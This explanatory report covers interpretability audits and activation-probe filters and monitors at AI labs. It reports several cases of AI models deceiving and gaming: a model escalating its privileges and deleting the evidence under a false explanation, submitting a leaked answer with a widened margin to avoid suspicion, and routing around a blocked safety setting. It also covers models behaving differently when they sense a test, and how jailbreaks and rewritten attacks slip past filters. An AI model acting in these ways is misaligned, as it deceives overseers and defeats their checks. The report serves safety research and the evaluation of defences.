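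The same pattern appeared in five transcripts, each involving a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. This suggested that the model had learned to infer a user's "real" native language from hints in the prompt. The investigators guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

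This example best supports using the tool in audits, because investigators got a specific hypothesis from the descriptions that they could test without trusting the descriptions. The matching training examples make the explanation convincing, although only retraining the model without them would establish the cause directly.

In a second case, the autoencoder supported a less alarming explanation than the transcript alone did. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that investigators had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Anthropic's researchers concluded that it had registered the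 mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how strongly internal features influence an output, confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result, but it did not test the conclusion about intent.

Investigators can also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering vector. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore captured something that affected the output, though the edit did not reliably give the model a coherent new plan.

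### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. Investigators can count how often a model states that a scenario looks like a test, but it might recognise a test without saying so. In a blackmail test similar to the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

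To measure test awareness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a language model judge found that at least one description showed awareness of a test. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

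By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never stated any awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated that rate as an approximate noise floor.

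Fifty sessions are too few to estimate the baseline rate in ordinary use precisely. A result of two in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary use. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a much higher rate, 26%, for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name, though, so the model may only have recognised a well-known benchmark, which is less worrying than detecting safety tests and behaving better in them.

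The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, because each extra description is another chance for a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Because nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should make recognition more or less likely:

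- **Steering:** They built a vector from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. Adding it increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness on all six.
- **Realistic prompts:** They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were within the margin of error.

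The realistic rewritten prompts are a more independent check than steering because they don't directly change anything inside the model. Steering may show only that the verbalizer can read a direction the researchers inserted. Together with the comparison between tests and real sessions, the rewritten prompts are good evidence that the method detects some unstated awareness.

The autoencoder also misses some cases, since in the blackmail test the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. Part of the reason is that investigators sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even tokens right next to the model's statement had descriptions that did not mention a test. This was the only evaluation with many written statements to compare with the descriptions, so the method could be missing unstated awareness in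 other evaluations too.

Anthropic also tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, by suppressing the relevant directions during automated audits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But suspicion may also help it recognise malicious requests, in which case steering removed an ability that the model would still have had with real users. Steering can also have unrelated side effects, so the increase alone does not show which explanation is right.

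### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary model should find, so researchers can measure success by planting a problem and seeing whether an investigator discovers it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research by Marks and colleagues. The model's training data included made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of these systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

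The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an autoencoder or search the training data. To succeed, it had to find the root cause, namely that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Just noticing the chocolate was not enough. The researchers compared several sets of tools:

| Training data available to the agent | Without an autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder | With a natural language autoencoder |
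|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable improvement | Some agents found the root cause |
| Original training text only | Search worked well | No reliable improvement | No improvement |
| All training data | Search worked less well | No reliable improvement | Higher success rate |

The top row is the most important result because an outside auditor may not have access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent requested a recipe, identified the chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward model biases. The autoencoder's own training data did not contain the made-up documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it probably retained information from them.

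The other rows show how effective a simple text search can be. Agents with only the original training text often searched for "reward model" and found the false study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they concentrated on the later stages of training, where the study did not appear. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents explain odd behaviours they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

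The result depended heavily on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. The output of an autoencoder two-thirds of the way through, the depth they used for Opus 4.6, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An investigator with a new model would not know in advance which layer to read and might have to train several autoencoders.

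The benchmark also covers only one model with one planted secret. Claude models acted as both investigator and judge, although two researchers checked the judge against 22 reports they had graded by hand. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. The change may have been justified, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

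### J-space

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a cheaper way to read activations as words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in an activation affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J, and then calculate

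word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax converts the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words form a short list that describes the activation. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one text. The researchers call the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions "J-space".

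In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's output. In some tests it also showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not before. This agrees with the steering results for Opus 4.6, though removal could also have side effects. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit reward model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

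The lens doesn't use a verbalizer, so it cannot produce a detailed but false account. But its basic form covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The lists of words it produces also need much interpretation. "Fake" might mean that the model has recognised a test or noticed a forged email within the scenario. Both altered models had planted problems, so the researchers already knew which words would be significant.

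### What system cards report

Anthropic used steering to study evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model in 2025. By April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview combined steering with sparse autoencoder features, verbalizer descriptions and probes. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, usually without the model stating it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the investigators read one fixed token at the start of each Mythos Preview response instead of the 50 random tokens they read for Opus 4.6.

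The card's most striking cases come from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. The model claimed in a code comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy. Meanwhile, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence cast doubt on an explanation that was at least plausible from the text alone.

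In another case, the model ran a database search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that this was an accident. The model then submitted the leaked answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a text monitor with access to that reasoning could have caught the cheating.

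The tools sometimes gave conflicting results. In one case, after a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, while the verbalizer described the plan as a legitimate solution. Anthropic concluded that the features had tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. That explanation is consistent with both results, but an investigator who had only the features might have reported a knowing violation.

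The label on a feature or direction is a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made an earlier version of Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because it deliberated less. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards "calm" had reduced blackmail. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made Mythos Preview less likely to search for passwords, because it began to refuse the task. Weakening the feature also reduced this behaviour, because the model then didn't consider the risky approach.

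Investigators also struggled to explain why training had made some misbehaviour more common. The effects of individual features changed during training, with no clear pattern. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes worked better.

Later cards contain similar findings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals and that its internal activity indicates that it knows they are transgressive. Claude models are also saying more often that they suspect a test. Anthropic found significantly more of this in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour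 in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI's main evidence on covert behaviour in GPT-6 Astra comes from written reasoning, and Google DeepMind's best-documented use of activations is in misuse filters. Neither is much help in judging whether Anthropic's audit methods would work as well on other companies' models.

### Effects on release decisions

No finding from a model's activations appears to have determined whether the model was released. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, became considerably more deceptive when investigators suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model.

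In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Internal evidence can be useful even when it does not decide whether a model is released. Investigators traced the Russian replies to faulty training data, which a developer can correct. Such findings may also affect how much a company trusts its other tests. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much these findings mattered, because the published assessments combine them with behavioural tests, transcript reviews and outside evaluations.

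An audit that finds no problems would be stronger grounds for release if investigators knew how many problems their methods miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Planting a secret in a model, as was done with Haiku 3.5, is one way to measure what the methods miss, but a problem that arises by accident may be less distinct or occur in a layer that investigators don't examine.

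After four cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models had access to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic searched its records for others it had overlooked. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. For problems visible only in a model's activations, investigators have fewer than four naturally occurring cases in which the answer has been confirmed, so they cannot test a search even this well.

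## Deployed filters against misuse

Filters against misuse have less time to run than audits do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of such a filter in January 2026. Anthropic's filter screens for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's screens for assistance with cyberattacks. Both are cascades with a probe as the first stage and a language model as the second.

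### What a cascade costs

As in the laboratory cascades, the average cost of checking an exchange depends mainly on r, the share of traffic that the probe passes on:

c(probe) + r × c(classifier)

Suppose again that the probe uses 0.1 units of compute per exchange and the classifier uses 100. The table compares this probe with a small language model that uses a third as much compute as the classifier.

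| First stage | Share passed on (r) | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Small language model | 10% | 33.3 + 0.10 × 100 | 43.3 |
| Small language model | 5% | 33.3 + 0.05 × 100 | 38.3 |
| Probe | 5% | 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 | 5.1 |

When the first stage is a small language model, it accounts for most of the cost. When the first stage is a probe, nearly all of the cost comes from the second stage, so halving r to 2.5% would almost halve the total, while a free probe would save only 2%.

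Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested both kinds of cascade at Anthropic. In the first, a small language model passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size, and the small model used about 77% of the total compute (33.3 / 43.3, from the second row). In the second, a probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula predicts that the second cascade would use roughly one-eighth as much compute as the first, which matches the saving the researchers report.

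The cascade misses more attacks when r is lower. If the probe passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1% of all harmful exchanges.

### How Anthropic's probe works

Anthropic trains its filters, called constitutional classifiers, on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The first generation checked prompts and answers separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

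Attackers later found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The newer classifier therefore reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system harder to break but increased the compute needed for filtering by half, so the researchers looked for a first stage that used less.

The probe they chose is linear, but it reads every layer at once. It joins the activations from all layers into one long list and gives each number a weight:

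score = w·[h₁; h₂; …; h_L] + b

For a model the size of GLM-5, the list would have 479,232 numbers. Scoring a token with the probe would take about a million arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter language model. Using fewer layers made the probe less accurate in every variant the researchers tried.

Two changes to the training made a large difference. The first was to smooth the probe's scores during training by averaging them over the last 16 tokens. In the earlier example, suspicious tokens have a raw score of 5 and ordinary ones have −2. One suspicious token among 15 ordinary ones gives an average of −1.6, which looks harmless, while ten suspicious tokens among six ordinary ones give 2.4. In deployment, Anthropic replaces this average with a moving average like the one in its 2025 study of classifiers that need little compute, because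 that requires storing only one number between tokens.

The second change concerns labels. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless, although that is the right score at that point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

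loss = Σₜ wₜ × lossₜ, where wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score and lossₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. If an exchange has only two scored positions, with smoothed scores of −2 and 3, their weights are 0.007 and 0.993.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.59 | 3.03 |

The weighted loss adds little penalty for the probe's low score at the start of a harmful exchange. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the penalty nearly doubles. This suits a filter that runs during generation, because one alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

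When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines the exchange. The classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25. If the probe score is 4 instead, the final score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0, the system would release the first answer and block the second.

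The researchers had tested this idea on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the other, based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

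Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with either classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is some of the best evidence that a probe and a text monitor can miss different cases, though Raghav's experiment with secrets did not find this. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but equal weights did almost as well.

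### Red-teaming and real traffic

Anthropic also paid people to attack four successive versions of its filter, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had to find a single strategy for extracting answers to eight dangerous questions. A strategy worked on a question if it drew out at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. The researchers counted it as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight.

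| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Filtering cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

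The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If it had been as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the campaigns for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and offered larger rewards for strategies that worked on all eight. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

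In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final version, which uses a probe. The same was true of the cascade of two language models until experts outside the bounty programme broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final version is therefore encouraging, but it depends on who has tried to find one.

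Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text classifier because attackers have less control over a model's activations than over its output. The red-teaming did not test this claim separately, because participants attacked the whole system. Software errors can also defeat even an accurate filter. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks.

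To measure false alarms, Anthropic ran the final version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. That is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million exchanges. Anthropic's announcement presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper counts all refusals and doesn't report how many were justified. For example, if 100 of every million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes.

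It is also unclear whether users saw these refusals. The paper's main text calls the month a shadow deployment, its appendix says the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, and the announcement refers only to deployment. The 0.05% is best read as a measurement on real traffic, taken when the filter may not yet have been blocking answers.

The announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's rate of 0.38%. In the table, however, the researchers' rebuilt version of that system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from there is about a third. The two intermediate versions also refused fewer requests than the final one. The probe's main benefit was that it needed little compute.

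Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the Haiku classifier needs the same amount of computation whichever model it protects. Part of the overall saving is unrelated to probes, because moving to a newer classifier with a more efficient pipeline had already cut the classifier's computation by a factor of three.

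### Why long inputs broke earlier probes

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens. Users can paste in an entire code repository, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines of it. The researchers trained on roughly 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short, and then tested on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, where the older probe designs failed in two opposite ways.

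Averaging dilutes the signal, and in very long documents attention no longer prevents this. In the earlier 10,000-token example, the attention probe scored 3.24. If the same ten suspicious tokens appear in a 900,000-token document, the other tokens together outweigh them, and the score falls to −1.78. In the researchers' tests, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of long attacks, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%.

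Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but false alarms then add up over tokens, as they do over an agent's steps. If each token had a one-in-10-million chance of exceeding the threshold and errors were independent, about 9% of harmless 900,000-token inputs would exceed it at least once. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs.

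The researchers tried two new designs. In both, each activation first passes through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list y. Several sets of weights, called heads, then look for different signs of an attack. MultiMax takes the highest score that each head gives to any token and adds the results:

score = Σ over heads of maxₜ (v·yₜ)

Document length no longer dilutes the score, and no single head decides the result. The second design, the rolling-mean attention probe, divides the text into overlapping windows of ten tokens, calculates an attention-weighted average within each window, and takes the highest average as the score. Ten suspicious tokens in a row then give a score of 5 whether the document has 10,000 tokens or 900,000. A single odd token still has some influence, but its neighbours can outweigh it unless its attention weight is high.

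Training on long inputs would be the more obvious solution, but it involves a very large amount of data. For a model the size of GLM-5, a million-token input produces more than 6 billion numbers at a single layer, or about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues trained one attention probe this way, and it worked well but cost 22 times as much to train.

### What the Gemini tests showed

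The tests covered four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of attack. Experts in cybersecurity wrote or selected many of the examples, including harmless questions that sound like attacks. No prompt appeared in both training and test data. For some of these categories, the table shows the share of harmless prompts flagged or the share of attacks missed. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompts.

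| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
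| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

MultiMax found nearly all long attacks but still flagged too much harmless text. The rolling-mean probe better balanced detecting attacks with avoiding false alarms, and the researchers selected it for further work. On long inputs, it performed about as well as the attention probe trained on such inputs.

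The new designs did not solve the other problems. The rolling-mean probe missed more than a quarter of attacks that developed over several messages, possibly because the training data contained only 41 such conversations. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten. The linear probe with the moving average missed far fewer attacks of both kinds, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

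To compare the monitors, the researchers combined all the error rates into one score, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The prompted Flash model had an error of 2.04% on this measure, and the rolling-mean probe had 2.64%. The main results show the best probes beating only the smallest language model, Flash-Lite (3.71%), although the researchers claim in places that they beat the language models in general. The stronger argument for the rolling-mean probe is that its error is close to Flash's at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

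A cascade of the two had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error overlap. It works differently from Anthropic's. The system trusts the probe when its score is very low or very high, and asks Flash only about the cases in between:

- Score at or below t₁: treat the prompt as harmless.
- Score between t₁ and t₂: let Flash decide.
- Score at or above t₂: treat the prompt as an attack.

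The paper gives the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. It gives the cost as about a fiftieth of checking everything with Flash, which by the cost formula means that r, the share sent to Flash, was at most 2%. These figures can agree only if r is the share of text rather than of prompts, and if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. That is plausible, since some inputs have a million tokens and others a few dozen. The share on real traffic could be different, because the test data contained far more attacks than ordinary use does.

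Some of the best probe designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an ordinary attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between that probe and a perfect score. It rediscovered MultiMax early on. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53% and flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts, but missed 32% of multi-turn attacks. The search used some long inputs to choose between designs, so its results on long inputs are less independent than those of the hand-made probes.

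The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to generate test attacks, but their scoring rule counted a missing response as a success. As a result, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed the rule and also found that part of the apparent progress in probe design came from lucky random starting points.

### Two filters compared

The two papers measure different things, so their numbers don't show which filter is better.

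| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse covered in the paper | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Text covered | Prompt and answer | Prompt only, including earlier messages |
| Activations | All layers | One middle layer |
| What reaches the second stage | Everything above a threshold | Only uncertain cases |
| Second stage | Trained classifier, combined with the probe | Prompted language model, which decides alone |
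| Longest inputs in probe tests | 20,000 tokens | About 1 million tokens |
| Main known weaknesses | One high-risk vulnerability; more flags on harmless science | Multi-turn and rewritten attacks |

Anthropic's filter reads the answer as well as the prompt, so it may catch attacks whose purpose is hidden in the request but becomes obvious in the response. Google DeepMind's filter has to classify requests earlier, and in a subject where harmful and legitimate ones look alike. These differences may explain part of the gap in miss rates. But Anthropic's offline tests stopped at 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about longer text, the problem that occupied Google DeepMind most. Kramár and colleagues didn't test a probe that reads all layers, and the two approaches might work well together.

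The evidence also comes from different stages of deployment. Both companies measured detection offline, on prepared attacks. Anthropic added a human red-teaming campaign and a month of real traffic. Google DeepMind used samples of past user traffic, with personal information removed, to estimate false alarms. Its paper reports no results from the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

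### Where the filters run now

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. The security company NeuralTrust reports that in Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a probe screens the activations of all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model. The filter lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code because this is a normal part of secure development. It blocks the same work on compiled programs, where the purpose is more often offensive. Vetted security professionals can apply to have blocks lifted.

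The classifiers used with other models may or may not be probes. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers route flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, so Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work. The company designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges, except that they allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. It describes Sonnet 5's safeguards as similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

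False alarms seem to be much more common in some of these newer filters than in the January test. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimates that roughly 5% of ordinary queries trigger Fable 5's safeguards, a hundred times the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. This is one commentator's rough estimate, and it combines cybersecurity, biology and work on frontier models, but the 0.05% rate evidently doesn't apply to every model and subject. Developers can set a lower threshold when another model answers flagged queries, because a false alarm then does less harm than a refusal would. Anthropic later revised its biology classifier's rules with experts' help and retrained it, and says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it now flags many fewer harmless requests.

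A filter also can only catch misuse in the traffic it runs on. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered conversations with contractors who gave feedback for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Other exceptions are deliberate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says that organisations testing its models' cyber abilities, and some early-access partners, use versions with weaker safeguards.

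Google gives less detail about its current products. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) refers to "safety filters" outside the model, which could be probes, text classifiers or both. OpenAI also screens in layers. The first layer of its GPT-5 safeguards was a fast classifier that only checked whether a conversation concerned biology.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published the following about its live probes:

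- The detection rate on real traffic. A company could estimate this by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged exchanges or by regularly inserting test attacks.
- The share of alarms that reviewers confirm.
- The thresholds. Secrecy is easier to justify here, since an attacker could use them.
- Full coverage, including which products, languages and model versions each probe protects.
- How closely the probes now in use match the published designs.

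### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented deployment outside the large laboratories is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Its filter looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents so it can remove them before passing the text on. Goodfire and Rakuten's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains how the filter works.

Rakuten runs its probe on a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rather than on the model that answers the user. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations from one of Llama's middle layers into features, which a standard classifier uses to label each token as part of a piece of personal data or not. This takes more compute than a probe on the main model, because the second model has to process every message. But it can remove private information before the text reaches an outside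 provider, and it doesn't need retesting whenever the main model changes. Like a text monitor, it has no access to the main model's internal state, though it uses another model's activations.

Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' data, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on sparse autoencoder features recognised more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. This contradicts most earlier comparisons. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages, the use of Japanese, and the need to classify single tokens instead of whole texts. In English-only tests on synthetic data, the sparse autoencoder features had no advantage. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*,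 an interview with two Goodfire employees, also list personal data among the tasks on which such features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

The comparison with ordinary methods is also mixed. DeBERTa, a much smaller text model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task, found as many exact matches as the best probe and more partial ones. Goodfire argues that probes are more flexible, because a developer who already runs the second model can add new ones at almost no cost and without disturbing the old ones. The probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than large language models with similar accuracy. It reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the developers asked the same Llama model to find the data.

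The system avoids the long-input problem by splitting messages into overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens. Goodfire notes that probes can have trouble with long inputs because activations tend to grow as the context gets longer. Short pieces suit personal data, since a phone number is usually recognisable from the words around it. Short pieces would work less well against the attacks that Google DeepMind's probes missed, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages.

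Rakuten deployed the probes after these tests. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* claims strong performance in production but gives no detection or false positive rates for it. The 44 million in the title are Rakuten's monthly users in Japan, not necessarily people whose messages the filter has checked.

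## Monitoring agents during training and use

The filters at Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for users who want to misuse a model. In August 2026, OpenAI described probes as part of a system that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself during training, testing and everyday use. An agent may work for hours before it misbehaves, but usually nobody is waiting for a reply, so the system can investigate suspicious behaviour instead of immediately allowing or blocking an answer.

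### A gap in coverage

OpenAI already monitored some of its agents before it built this system. In March 2026 it described a monitor that read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader objected that OpenAI had compared the monitor's alarms with problems employees had reported, an easy test that shows little about agents that try to evade detection. Someone who appeared to work at OpenAI replied that an agent would first have to plan the evasion, and that models at the time seemed unable to control their reasoning well enough to hide such a plan. This argument is weaker now because GPT-6 Astra has much more control over what it writes.

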